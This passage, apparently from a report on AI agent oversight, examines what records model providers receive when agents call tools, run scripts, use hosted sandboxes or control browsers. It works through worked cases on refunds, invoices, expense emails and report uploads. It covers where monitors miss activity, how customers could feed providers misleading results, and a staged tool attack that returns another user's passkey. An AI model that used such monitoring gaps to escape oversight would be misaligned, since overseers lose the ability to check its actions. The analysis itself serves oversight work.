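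Download counts leave out most remote servers, because a client can use those without installing anything. The 65% figure therefore mainly describes the local arrangement and is weak evidence about the connections that providers make themselves. The counts also leave out cached copies, private package libraries, connectors built into chat applications, and servers that firms write for their own staff. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that internal MCP servers get more use than public ones. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers try out, not what firms run routinely.

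Cohere (2026), an AI company, gathered a larger collection of 696,291 tools from 123,069 public listings in May 2026, but says this measures what is available, not what people use. Operators of remote servers can count actual calls. Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP tools write data. That is about half of Stein's 65%, but the two figures are hard to compare because Atlassian's covers only its own products and Stein's mostly reflects software development tools.

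Knowing which tools are available is enough to answer some questions. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. A financial regulator can see from this that agents are gaining the means to move money, well before payments by agents show up in surveys. The count doesn't show how much money agents have moved, and providers' logs may not show it either, since Stein expects that providers do not monitor the highest-stakes uses.

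## Agent frameworks and scripts that customers run themselves

The harness determines what the model reads before it proposes a call and what happens to the call afterwards. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a software library that supplies ready-made parts of the agent loop. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, count more than a hundred frameworks and examine 1,575 agent projects on GitHub. They find that combining several frameworks with different functions has become the dominant approach. Their sample contains only public projects with more than 10 stars, so companies' private agents may differ.

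OpenAI's Agents SDK comes with a ready-made agent loop. LangGraph developers lay out the workflow as a graph of steps, some of which call a model while others run ordinary code. In both cases, the customer's own application normally runs the harness. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, the harness also handles things such as approvals, recovery from failures and the state of the run.

### What the harness decides

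OpenAI's *Running agents*, the guide to the SDK's Python version, describes a hook, `call_model_input_filter`, that edits the model's input just before each request. The sample code keeps only the last five items of the conversation. OpenAI also suggests using the hook to remove sensitive data or add instructions. Suppose a shopper mentions early on that a neighbour took in the parcel, then asks for a refund thirty messages later. With the five-item filter, the request that produces the refund call no longer includes the remark about the neighbour. The provider received that remark in an earlier request, but someone who reads only the later one would think the model had no reason to refuse.

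The SDK can pause a run until a person approves a call. If the person rejects it, the SDK sends the model a default message saying so, which the developer can replace with any other text. Because the default reports rejections without extra work from the developer, a rejection is probably more likely to reach the provider from this SDK than from a quickly written harness.

A harness can also rerun a failed tool without calling the model again. If the shop's first instruction to Stripe times out and the harness sends another, the provider's records show one proposed call although Stripe has two instructions. A harness that loses its connection to the provider may also repeat the model request, which leaves two proposed refunds in the provider's records when the shop ran only one.

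When a run reaches its turn limit, the developer's code can supply the final answer instead of the model. In OpenAI's example, the code returns a message saying that the agent couldn't finish within the limit. The developer can leave this message out of the history sent with later requests.

The harness controls when subagents, which are agents that handle part of a task, start and what they read. In the Agents SDK, one agent can hand a conversation to another, and a filter controls which messages the second agent receives. An optional beta feature collapses the whole earlier transcript into a single message. The developer also chooses the model for each run, and it need not come from OpenAI. LangGraph also lets developers choose the model. Databricks, a data-platform company, and Aleph Alpha's *Multi-Turn Conversations* both show LangGraph agents that call models through each company's own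 service.

### Where traces go

A trace is a log of an agent's run that developers use to find faults. It consists of spans, each covering one step, such as a model call or a tool call. The harness sends traces separately from its requests to the model, so the model provider may not receive them.

OpenAI receives traces from the Agents SDK by default. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says tracing is on in the normal server-side setup and usually covers model calls, tool calls with their outputs, and handoffs between agents. The source code in OpenAI's *Processors* posts this data to an OpenAI address under the customer's API key, and developers view it in a dashboard on OpenAI's site. Customers can turn tracing off for one run or all runs, or keep it on and leave out the inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Tracing* says organisations with zero data retention cannot use it.

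OpenAI may therefore have two records of one run, and the trace can be the fuller one because it can contain a tool result that the input filter removed before the next model request. But the customer's software writes the trace, so it is no more independent than a reported result. The trace can also have gaps. The exporter shortens any input or output above 100,000 bytes and gives up on a batch after three failed attempts. The SDK also drops spans when the queue is full, which by default happens at 8,192 items. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a step didn't happen.

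The exporter checks for an OpenAI API key before it sends anything, but it doesn't check whether the agent used an OpenAI model. A customer who uses the SDK with another company's model, but has an OpenAI key in their settings, could be sending OpenAI a log of that model's calls.

LangGraph's traces go to whatever service the developer connects. Databricks shows how to send them to MLflow, a tool for logging AI applications, and warns that LangGraph's steps don't appear there until the developer calls `autolog()`. The Databricks sample code also masks bank account numbers in the trace's records of tool calls, so even the customer's own trace may be incomplete. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, sells a tracing service called LangSmith, which developers normally switch on with an environment variable. In either setup, the model's provider doesn't receive the traces unless it also runs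 the tracing service.

### Joining requests into a session

OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide to the hosted Agents API, gives an example in which a single turn involved three agents, 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, all of which OpenAI's service recorded under one session. A harness on the customer's server could send the same work as 11 separate requests, mixed in with requests from every other run on the account. If the customer has 40 runs in progress and a request arrives with no identifier and no familiar text, a random guess about which run it belongs to has a 1 in 40 chance of being right.

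Much depends on where the customer keeps the conversation history. The developer-site edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* lists four options. In two of them, the customer keeps the history, either in the application's memory or in storage the customer chooses. In the other two, OpenAI stores it, and the customer sends only new messages with a conversation ID or the ID of the last response. OpenAI calls customer-controlled sessions the best default for developers who want lasting memory or approvals that can resume later. The choice of framework alone doesn't determine where the history is kept, since Aleph Alpha's LangGraph example carries a response ID from turn to turn while the company's server looks up the earlier messages.

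| Possible link | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account or API key | Which customer sent the requests | One key can serve thousands of runs |
| ID of the previous response | That a request continues a particular stored response | A subagent may start a new chain |
| Conversation ID | That requests belong to one stored conversation | Several systems can share a conversation, and one run can use several |
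| Shared history | That two requests contain the same earlier messages | The harness may shorten, summarise or copy the history |
| Trace or group ID | Which steps or runs the customer's software labels as related | The customer can choose the label, or switch off tracing |

Linking requests by their shared history works fairly well, because a resent conversation includes identifiers that the provider's servers generated. If two requests both contain the call `toolu_A1`, they almost certainly began as the same conversation. They may still belong to different runs, since the shop could copy a conversation after ten messages and let two agents continue it separately.

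The provider also needs a record to compare with, and it may not have kept one. OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows how a customer can turn off response storage and resend the history, including the model's encrypted reasoning.

The history can change between requests. OpenAI documents a command that removes the latest items from a stored session, for example when a user wants to correct a question. History can also be lost by accident. Wang and colleagues place 25% of the challenges developers discussed in a category that includes lost dialogue history and faulty memory management. Missing history is therefore poor evidence that a customer wanted to hide something.

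### One payment, three providers

Suppose the shop uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A model from provider A reads 30 overdue invoices and lists the payments to make. A cheaper model from provider B receives the list one line at a time and proposes each payment. A model from provider C then compares the payment instruction with the bank's confirmation. This design is sensible because the routine step costs less, and a checking model from another company may be less likely to repeat the first model's mistakes.

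Now suppose that a fraudster has slipped a forged invoice for €6,200 into the pile.

| Step | What the harness sends | What the provider's record contains | What the provider lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, provider A | 30 invoices, including the forged one | A written list of payments, with no tool call | Whether the shop paid anything |
| Execution, provider B | One line of the list and a payment tool | A proposed payment of €6,200 | The invoice behind the payment |
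| Checking, provider C | The payment instruction and the bank's confirmation | The answer "amounts match" | The invoice and the plan |

Provider A has the best chance of noticing the forgery, but its record looks like a writing task. Provider B has the proposed call, which looks like any other payment. Provider C has a report that the money left the shop's account, and its model correctly confirmed the amount. Only provider B's record contains a tool call, so a search for suspicious tool calls would probably find nothing wrong.

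An investigator could match the three requests by an invoice number that appears in all of them, but would need records from three companies. If one provider supplied all three models, the requests would at least be under the same shop account, although a busy account might contain hundreds of similar ones.

The shop could have built this agent with the Agents SDK and left tracing on. OpenAI could then receive spans for all three steps, even if its model handled only the checking. An investigator should ask which framework and which models the customer used, because the framework's maker may have the fullest record outside the shop.

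### 212 tool calls, run in three ways

A model can also write a script that calls tools, and then much of the work happens between two model responses. Suppose the shop's accountant asks an agent to check 200 expense records and email every employee who exceeded a limit. If 12 employees did, the job takes 200 lookups and 12 emails.

When the model calls tools directly, it proposes all 212 calls. If it makes one call per response, the harness sends 213 requests, one to start and one to return each result. If the model puts the 200 lookups into one response and the 12 emails into the next, the harness needs to send only three. Either way, if the harness returns the records in full, all 200 enter the model's context, the text it reads when it generates a response.

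Alternatively, the model could write this:

```python
over = []
for n in range(1, 201):
    r = json.loads(await get_expense({"record": n}))
    if r["amount"] > r["limit"]:
        over.append(r)
for r in over:
    await send_email({"to": r["employee"], "record": r["id"]})
print(f"Checked 200 records, emailed {len(over)} people")
```

If the shop's server runs the script, the provider sees one proposed call containing the code, and later one line of output. The code shows that the loop covers 200 records, but the number of emails depends on data the provider doesn't have. If the script took its record numbers from a file on the shop's server, the provider wouldn't know how many lookups there were either.

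Anthropic also offers to run such code itself. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how this works for tools that stay on the customer's side:

1. The model writes the script, and Anthropic runs it in a container, an isolated environment on its own infrastructure.
2. When the script reaches `get_expense`, it pauses, and the API sends the shop an ordinary `tool_use` block.
3. The shop looks up the record and returns the result, which goes to the waiting script and does not enter the model's context.
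4. The script continues to the next call. When it ends, the model receives only what it printed.

The script above waits for each result before it makes the next call, so the job again takes 213 requests. The model generates text only at the beginning and the end, but all 212 calls and their results pass through Anthropic's API. Each call also counts towards the customer's rate limit.

The difference between what the model reads and what the provider's systems receive matters when a tool call fails. Suppose the mail server rejects three of the 12 emails and `send_email` returns "address rejected" for each of the three, but the script ignores these return values and prints that it emailed 12 people. If the model had called the tool directly, it would have read the rejections and could have told the accountant.

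| | Direct calls | Script on the shop's server | Script in Anthropic's container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups and emails that the provider receives as separate calls | 212 | None | 212 |
| Expense records that the provider receives | 200 | None | 200 |
| Expense records in the model's context | 200 | None | None |
| Who receives the three rejections | The shop, the provider and the model | Only the shop | The shop and the provider's systems, but not the model |
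| When the provider can still intervene | Before it delivers each response | Before it delivers the script | Before the script starts, and at each pause |

With the container, the model would tell the accountant that 12 emails went out, even though Anthropic's own systems had handled three reports of emails that hadn't. A monitor that reads the API traffic could catch this error, but one that reads only the model's context would miss it. Someone who requests "the transcript" of such a run should therefore specify whether that includes the results that went to the script.

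The container also makes requests easier to link. Each call has a `caller` field that identifies the script run that made it, and Anthropic rejects a reply to a waiting script if the reply lacks the container's ID. The link is imperfect because customers can use one container for several related requests for up to 30 days.

If the shop takes more than about four minutes to return a result, the script receives a timeout error, and the model typically tries the call again. So a slow mail system could send an employee the same email twice. Anthropic's records would show the timeout and the second call, but not whether the first email had gone out.

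The script can't call tools for controlling a browser or desktop. It also can't call tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector, for which Anthropic contacts the server itself.

### Why customers use scripts

The main reason is cost. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* points out that every direct call needs a full pass through the model, and that intermediate results pile up in its context. In the worst case for the expense job, with one call per response, each request repeats all earlier calls and results. The number of call-and-result pairs that the model has to read over the whole job is

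$$0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 212 = \frac{212 \times 213}{2} = 22{,}578$$

If each pair takes 150 tokens, an invented figure, that is about 3.4 million input tokens. If the model groups its calls into two responses, it reads only 200 + 212 = 412 pairs, or about 62,000 tokens. With a script, the model reads none of the pairs, only its own code and one line of output.

Measured savings are smaller than this because few real jobs are so repetitive. On a project-management test with 75 tools, Anthropic found that programmatic calling reduced billed input tokens by roughly 38% without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent makes only one or two calls per turn, the cost rose by about 8% and scores stayed the same. Anthropic was measuring its own product, though it had little reason to invent the unfavourable result. The shop's refund agent resembles the customer-service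 test, so it would probably keep making direct calls that the provider can count.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on MCP in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. In the design they call code execution MCP, the model writes one program that calls the MCP tools as functions, and receives only the final result. They ran both this design and ordinary MCP calls with three OpenAI models on 34 tasks from a public benchmark, using 10 MCP servers.

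On average, the programs used fewer tokens and less time than direct calling, which often took dozens of turns, whereas most programs finished in one. Quality was similar on most tasks, but the programs did worse on some that involved three servers, typically because the model had left out a condition when it wrote the code. An agent that calls tools one at a time can notice such a mistake and adjust. The study included only four three-server tasks, and its models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) are several generations old, so the drop in quality may not apply to current models. The savings probably do apply, because they follow from the design.

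Code execution MCP also changes what the provider knows about an agent's tools. The request no longer has to list every tool, because the agent looks through the available servers and loads only the definitions it needs. If the shop's server offers 60 tools and the agent loads `get_expense` and `send_email`, the provider may never receive the other 58 definitions.

Privacy is another reason to use scripts, but it depends on where they run. An expense record can reveal a medical appointment or a confidential business trip. A script on the shop's own server can keep such details from the provider, as long as it doesn't print them. If the script runs in Anthropic's container, the records still pass through the company's API. Anthropic keeps container data for up to 30 days and excludes the feature from zero data retention. The model never reads the records in either case, which a privacy officer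 could easily take to mean that the provider never receives them. Using the shop's server is more private but takes more work. Anthropic warns that running the model's code outside a sandbox is unsafe, and that building and maintaining your own sandbox is complex.

Keeping data away from the model also removes a chance to catch errors. In one attack that Felendler and colleagues staged, a user asked which doors Emma could open. A malicious tool returned John's passkey instead of hers, the program used it in a database query, and the agent presented John's doors as Emma's. The code looked correct, and the query ran without an error. The researchers list this attack as a danger only for code execution MCP, but direct calling may also be vulnerable, since a model that read the passkey "P789012" would have had no obvious way to identify it as John's.

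## Agents that the provider hosts or supplies

Many customers use a harness that the provider wrote. It may run on the customer's computers or on the provider's, and the agent's commands may run somewhere else again. Suppose the shop wants an agent to send its October sales to its accountant, and the model proposes this command:

```bash
python3 send_report.py october
```

The script reads the shop's orders, writes them to `october.csv`, starts a second program to compress the file, uploads the result to the accountant's server and prints "report sent". If the shop's own harness runs the command, the provider receives that one line and whatever output the harness returns, though other arrangements can give the provider more.

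### Claude Code and Codex on the customer's machine

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are coding agents that developers can run on their own computers. The provider supplies the harness as a finished program. When a developer at the shop uses one, it runs the command on the developer's computer and sends the output to the provider with the next model request. The provider doesn't receive `october.csv` unless the agent opens it, and the upload leaves through the shop's network.

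A provider that wrote the harness knows what it normally sends, so a missing error message is less likely to be the fault of a hastily written program. But the customer still controls the computer. OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex harness, and a customer who wanted to mislead the company could run an altered copy. The agent can also damage the evidence. OpenAI notes in its advice on sandboxes that a harness inside the sandbox is within the same boundary as the commands that the model directs. On a laptop without a sandbox, a careless command could delete any log the harness keeps there.

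The controls are local too. A copy of Codex's source code on docs.rs, a site that documents software written in Rust, includes a sandbox policy, a policy for approving commands and an interrupt that the developer can use to abort the current task. OpenAI can refuse the next model request, but that will not stop an upload that has already started.

A provider may store the transcript even when the agent runs on the customer's machines. Companies can start Claude Code sessions from the web or a phone and run them on their own servers. According to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*, source code, secrets and the files a session creates stay on those servers. Prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so that people can resume the session on another device.

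Programs like these can also send telemetry, meaning usage and event data, separately from their model requests. An investigator should ask which version the customer ran and with what settings.

### OpenAI's harness with the customer's sandbox

In the Agents API, OpenAI runs the Codex harness on its own servers. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes three choices for the environment, the place where the agent runs commands and keeps files. The customer can go without one, use a sandbox that OpenAI hosts, or connect its own, such as a laptop or a container in its data centre. Without an environment, the agent has no built-in shell, so the shop would have to offer `send_report.py` as an ordinary function.

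OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how the customer's own environment works:

1. The shop's application creates a session. The API returns an ID for the environment and an address to connect to.
2. Inside its sandbox, the shop starts the executor, an OpenAI program called `codex exec-server`. The executor opens a connection to OpenAI.
3. The shop's application sends the task, and OpenAI's harness calls the model, which proposes the command.
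4. The harness sends the command over the open connection. The executor runs it and returns the result.
5. The harness passes the result to the model.

The shop's application doesn't forward the command or its result, so the shop's developers have no code at that point that might shorten the output or replace it with "OK". Going by the fields in OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for the API, the record could look like this, with the item's ID and status left out:

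```json
{"type": "command_execution",
 "command": "python3 send_report.py october",
 "cwd": "/workspace",
 "duration_ms": 4200,
 "exit_code": 0,
 "output": "report sent\n",
 "turn_id": "turn_31"}
```

The `cwd` field gives the folder in which the command ran. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it ends, and 0 normally means success. With an ordinary function call, OpenAI would have the exit code and the duration only if the shop chose to include them.

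This is better evidence than text that the shop's own code composed, but it still comes from a computer that OpenAI doesn't control. The shop could have replaced `python3` with a program that prints "report sent" and does nothing else. The record is more likely to mislead by accident. For example, a script that ignores a failed upload still returns 0. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* also warns that the API doesn't indicate whether it cut a command's output short, so the record may lack an error message that the script printed.

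The executor reads files and runs commands for the harness, so the harness could technically request the contents of `october.csv` or a list of running programs over the connection. The record of a command has no field for either. An investigator should therefore ask OpenAI both what it could have found out about this session and what it actually holds.

OpenAI has much less control over the sandbox's network. The executor needs access to two OpenAI addresses, and the shop's firewall controls all other connections, including the upload to the accountant. OpenAI can stop sending commands at any time, but once a command has started, only the shop can be sure of stopping it, because the process runs on the shop's machine.

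The shop can also route a connection to an MCP server through its sandbox. OpenAI's servers connect to the MCP server directly by default, but OpenAI's *MCP connections* describes a setting, `connection_origin`, that starts the connection in the agent's environment instead. This lets the agent reach servers on a private network. If the shop supplies the environment, the server's answer passes through the shop's machine before reaching OpenAI, so OpenAI no longer receives it independently of the shop. The records of both kinds of call have the same fields, so an investigator should also request the agent's configuration, which shows where the connection starts.

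### Anthropic's version and rented sandboxes

Anthropic divides the work in much the same way. In its *Self-hosted sandboxes*, Anthropic runs the agent, and the customer runs a worker, a program that claims waiting sessions from a queue, carries out each tool call locally and posts the result back. The API rejects attempts to attach files to such a session, so the shop itself would have to put its orders in the sandbox.

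Anthropic states that tool inputs and outputs still go to its systems in this arrangement, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. The shop can keep `october.csv` to itself, but Anthropic receives "report sent" and would receive the whole file if the agent printed it. The software company Red Hat is therefore misleading at best when it tells customers that their execution results stay on their own infrastructure.

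According to Anthropic's *Security model*, the company also does not inspect or verify the customer's sandbox image, the set of programs and files from which the sandbox starts. So it would have no particular reason to notice a fake `python3` in the image.

A sandbox described as the customer's may belong to a third company. Blaxel's *OpenAI Agents API* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI manages the agent and its session while Blaxel supplies the computer. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes one in which Cloudflare provides the sandboxes for Anthropic's agents and controls their outgoing traffic. Such a company may be able to observe files, programs and connections that the model's provider can't.

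### When the provider runs the commands as well

If the shop chooses the OpenAI-hosted environment, it has to give the script and the orders to OpenAI, whose systems then run the command. OpenAI gets the output and exit code directly, so the shop can't change them on the way. But the shop wrote the script, and `send_report.py` could print "report sent" without sending anything. Someone with access to OpenAI's infrastructure could discover this by reading the script, as long as the file still exists.

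Because OpenAI runs the sandbox, it could in principle observe every file, program and connection inside it. The command record it documents for customers, the same one as before, is much narrower. It has no field for the compression program, the files that changed or the address of the accountant's server. OpenAI may well keep other logs for security or billing, but an investigator would have to ask whether any of them recorded the connection.

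Files can also disappear, because OpenAI may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals. When a turn (one round of the agent's work on a task) completes, OpenAI saves a fixed copy of everything in the folder `/workspace/outputs`, and customers can download it even after the sandbox has expired. A copy of `october.csv` in any other folder can be lost with the sandbox.

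Even a full log of network traffic might not contain the report. If the script encrypts its upload, as most web software does, the log would show the destination and the amount of data but not the contents. The exception is traffic to which the provider adds a password. OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to a separate tool for running commands, describes a component that replaces a placeholder with the real password in requests to approved destinations. The component presumably has to read at least part of each request to do this.

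Hosting makes it much easier to tell which agent did what. Each command record identifies its turn, and the turn's record identifies the subagent responsible, or lists no subagent if the main agent did the work. An investigator can establish which agent sent the report without comparing any text. The provider may have more information than the customer, because the API can return messages between agents in encrypted form. The customer's saved history is also incomplete. OpenAI says that an application can use it to recover completed work, but not every intermediate event that the application missed. All this also applies when the customer uses its own sandbox, because it depends on who runs the harness.

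### Restricting the network and stopping a command

A hosted sandbox lets the provider enforce limits that it could only recommend to customers who run their own. OpenAI's sandbox allows outgoing connections by default, but the customer can block them all or restrict them to a list of 1 to 100 exact host names. If the shop allows only the accountant's server, an attacker who tampers with the script can't send the orders to his own server. The script could still send the accountant the wrong orders, because the list restricts only where data is sent.

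Anthropic offers similar lists. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) gives the company's example of an agent that fixes broken software builds and might need access only to the code and package servers. Customers who host the sandbox must enforce the list in their own firewall, and Anthropic may not see a mistake there.

The provider can also intervene while a command is running, by ending the process or shutting down the whole sandbox. OpenAI's API streams a command's output as it appears, so a monitor can read it before the command finishes. This would help with a program that prints each file name before deleting the file, but not with `send_report.py`, which prints nothing until the upload is over.

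Customers can cancel a turn themselves in the Agents API, but if a developer only closes the stream of events from OpenAI, the agent keeps working. In Anthropic's service, customers can send an interrupt that Anthropic says "pauses agent execution and returns control to the user". They can also allow or deny a tool call that is waiting for confirmation.

### A product name that covers three arrangements

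When Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in April 2026, it ran both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced that customers could supply the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the company keeps the event history on its servers in both cases, and customers can retrieve all of it.

On 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* announced a private beta in which customers run the whole service themselves. According to Help Net Security, the customer operates the server, the workers that run commands and a database of session history. The software still logs every tool call and its result, but the customer now holds the log.

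The model remains outside the customer's network, so an outside company still receives the model requests. That company need not be Anthropic, because customers can send requests through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. If the customer sends them directly to Anthropic, Anthropic sees proposed calls and reported results, much as it would with a harness the customer wrote.

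Someone who learns that an agent "ran on Claude Managed Agents" knows very little about who has its records. Anthropic may have run every command, or it may have run none of them and have no session history.

### Single tools on the provider's servers

A customer can also run its own harness and have the provider run only certain tools, such as web search or code execution. OpenAI's shell tool runs commands in OpenAI's container in hosted mode and through the customer's software in local mode.

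The hosted and local modes both use `shell_call` for the command and `shell_call_output` for the result. Hosted output arrives in OpenAI's response and local output arrives in the customer's next request, so the message containing the output shows who produced it.

In hosted mode, `send_report.py` would probably fail at first, because OpenAI gives these containers no outgoing network access by default. Sandboxes in the Agents API do have it by default. An administrator at the shop would have to approve the accountant's address for the whole organisation, and the shop's software would then have to allow that address in the request. An investigator who knows only that a command ran "in OpenAI's sandbox" can't tell which default applied.

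Anthropic's `server_tool_use` marker shows who was supposed to run a tool, but not whether the tool ran. Suppose a single model response contains a call to fetch the accountant's upload instructions from the web, which Anthropic runs, and a call to a local command, which the shop runs. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains that the API fetches the page only after the shop has returned the result of the local command. If the shop's program crashes before that, the record contains a request for a page that was never fetched. The evidence that a server-side tool ran is the result block with the matching identifier, which may appear in a later response.

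### Who can observe the command

The table shows `send_report.py` under each of the four arrangements. "Can inspect" means that the party controls the machine, whether or not it keeps a log. If the shop rents its sandbox from another company, that company may be able to see whatever the shop can.

| | Provider's program on the shop's machine | Provider's harness, shop's sandbox | Provider's harness and sandbox | Shop's harness, provider's hosted shell |
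|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The shop as run; the provider as proposed | The shop as run; the provider as its harness sent it | The provider as run; the shop through the API | The provider as run; the shop through the API |
| Output | The shop directly; the provider as the program reports it | The shop directly; the provider as the executor or worker reports it | The provider directly; the shop through the API | The provider directly; the shop through the API |
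| Files | The shop; the provider gets what enters the conversation | The shop; the provider gets what its harness reads or writes | The provider can inspect them; the shop can download them | The provider can inspect them; the shop can download them |
| Processes | The shop can inspect them | The shop can inspect them | The provider can inspect them | The provider can inspect them |
| Network traffic | The shop can inspect it | The shop can inspect it | The provider can inspect it | The provider can inspect it |
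| Halting the work | The shop can end the process; the provider can refuse the next model request | The shop can end the process; the provider can stop sending commands | The provider can end the process; the shop can cancel the turn | The provider can end the process; the shop can delete the container |

The two columns on the right look alike for a single command but differ over a whole run. A customer who runs the harness can mix hosted commands with local ones and with other companies' models, which leaves the provider with first-hand evidence of only some of the steps.

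### What remains outside a hosted record

Even if OpenAI hosts everything and logs the upload in full, it can't see what happens inside the accountant's server, just as it can't see inside the MCP server in a direct connection. OpenAI wouldn't know if the server accepted the file but later rejected it because a column was missing. It also can't see what the shop's own function tools do, because they still run in the shop's application.

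A hosted record also doesn't show that anyone has read it. The Agents API can report a turn as completed even if one of its tools failed, so OpenAI tells customers to inspect the agent's output. The record may include the failure, as an exit code of 1, without anyone having noticed it. People can hardly review every command at scale. To use invented figures, if a provider hosted a million commands a day and a reviewer needed 20 seconds for each, reviewing one day's commands would take about 5,600 hours, or a full working day for nearly 700 people. Automated monitors can check far more, but an investigator who wants to show that a provider knew about a command needs evidence that a monitor flagged it or a person opened it.

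### Why customers choose each arrangement

Most reasons for using an agent that the provider hosts or supplies are unrelated to what the provider can see. Running a harness takes work, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that this work does not set most organisations' products apart. The harness also needs tuning for each model. OpenAI rates the effort of building an agent as low with the Agents API, medium with the Agents SDK and high with the Responses API.

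Hosting may also improve results. Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, success rates on structured file generation were up to 10 points higher than with a standard loop. A customer quoted by OpenAI reports that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. The companies selling these products chose both figures, so the figures are weak evidence of what a typical customer would gain.

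The fees are low. At launch, Anthropic charged $0.08 per hour of active running time on top of the usual price for tokens. If the shop ran 1,000 sessions a month, each active for six minutes, it would pay $8 plus tokens. OpenAI charges nothing extra for its harness, although customers who use its sandbox pay for the container. Self-hosting takes staff time instead, so Anthropic recommends its hosted version of Claude Code to most enterprises.

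Companies that supply their own sandbox mostly want to reach internal systems or keep data in-house. Anthropic's customers mention databases they don't want to expose to the internet, and rules that require source code to stay on their own infrastructure. Using their own sandbox solves the first problem better than the second, since tool results still go to the provider. It also doesn't change where the session is stored. The Agents API supports data residency only in the United States, so a company that must keep its records in Europe would need a different service.

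Credentials are another reason. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes and private MCP connections as a way to control credentials at the network's edge instead of inside the agent. If the shop puts the accountant's password in an ordinary sandbox setting, any code the model writes can read it. Both providers can keep passwords in a vault outside the sandbox and add them only to outgoing requests. This protects against a manipulated agent, but the shop has to trust the provider with its passwords. In Anthropic's fully self-hosted version, the shop can keep them in its own password system. Help Net Security cautions that the protection covers only MCP tools and certain API calls, so customers should check any other service the agent uses.

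A shop with a simple reporting task has few of these reasons to run its own sandbox, while a bank whose agent works inside its payment systems has several. Providers therefore probably have their best evidence about agents with limited access, and have to rely on customers' reports for many of the agents that could do the most damage.

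## Computer use through screenshots and clicks

Many websites have no function or MCP server that an agent could call. An airline may sell tickets only through pages meant for people, so an agent booking a flight has to use those pages. With computer use, the model receives a screenshot, proposes a click or a keystroke, and receives another screenshot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer this to developers, although Google still labels its version a preview.

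Suppose the shop wants to send a buyer, Dana, from San Francisco to a trade fair in Honolulu on 30 June and back on 6 July. The fare is $640. An agent could book the trip in a browser that the shop runs, in one that the provider runs, or in Dana's own browser.

### Screenshots, clicks and "OK"

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes 17 operations, including clicking, typing, zooming and taking a screenshot. The customer's application carries out all of them. Once the model has seen the airline's search page, it might propose three at once (shortened here):

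```json
[{"type": "tool_use", "name": "left_click",
  "input": {"coordinate": [640, 310]}},
 {"type": "tool_use", "name": "type",
  "input": {"text": "Honolulu"}},
 {"type": "tool_use", "name": "screenshot",
  "input": {}}]
```

The coordinates count pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The shop's harness clicks there in its own browser, types the word, captures the screen and sends back three results. Only the third needs an image, and Anthropic tells developers that a short text such as "OK" is enough for the other two. An "OK" for the click means only that the harness reports having clicked. The click may have missed the destination field, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

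If an action fails, the harness should skip the rest of the batch and return a fixed sentence beginning "Not executed" for each action it skipped. If the harness follows this rule, the provider can tell fairly clearly from the results where the batch stopped.

OpenAI's computer tool works in much the same way, except that one `computer_call` contains a list of actions and the harness returns one screenshot for the whole list. The call arrives with the status "completed", which means that the model has finished generating the call, not that the harness has run any of the actions.

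Batching actions reduces the number of screenshots the provider receives. If the booking takes 30 clicks and keystrokes over six minutes (invented figures), a screenshot after each action would give the provider 30 images. A screenshot after each batch of three actions would give it 10, or one every 36 seconds on average.

Google's sample code takes one screenshot after running all the actions in a response and attaches it to every result, so three images in the record can show the same moment. If the model proposes an action that the sample doesn't recognise, the code prints a warning on the customer's machine and returns a result with no error in it.

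### Reading a click in the record

The name of a proposed call to `issue_refund` indicates its purpose, but a click at pixel [870, 612] could buy a ticket or close a cookie notice. Someone who searches a provider's records by tool name can't identify payments made this way, because they appear only as clicks. The customer's choice of interface therefore determines how much the provider can learn from the record about the last step of Dana's booking.

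| Interface | What the provider receives | What identifies the button |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and coordinates | A click at [870, 612] | The previous screenshot |
| Google's coordinates with a stated intent | A click at x = 604, y = 680, and "Pay for the flight" | The model's description and the previous screenshot |
| Labelled page elements | A click on `ref_12` | An earlier result that lists `ref_12` as the button "Pay $640" |
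| A script that controls the browser | Code that clicks the button named "Pay $640" | The code |

The third row follows Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, in which the harness labels the buttons, links and fields on a page. The labels often don't cover content embedded from another site, including many payment forms, so the model may have to use coordinates instead for steps an investigator cares about, such as a payment.

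Google's newer models include an `intent` with each action, which makes a record easier to search. But the model writes the intent before the click, so "Pay for the flight" can be attached to a click that hits something else. Google's coordinates run from 0 to 1,000 on any screen, and the harness converts them to pixels. An x of 604 becomes pixel 869 in a window 1,440 pixels wide. If someone widens the window to 1,600 pixels without updating the harness, the click lands almost 100 pixels left of the button, perhaps on a box that adds travel insurance. The proposed call is the same whether the click hits the button or misses it, although the next screenshot may reveal the mistake.

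For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends the approach in the last row, in which the model writes a script that operates the browser or desktop. Code that names the buttons it clicks is easier to understand than a list of coordinates, but the provider gets a screenshot only if the script sends one back.

### The booking in the shop's browser

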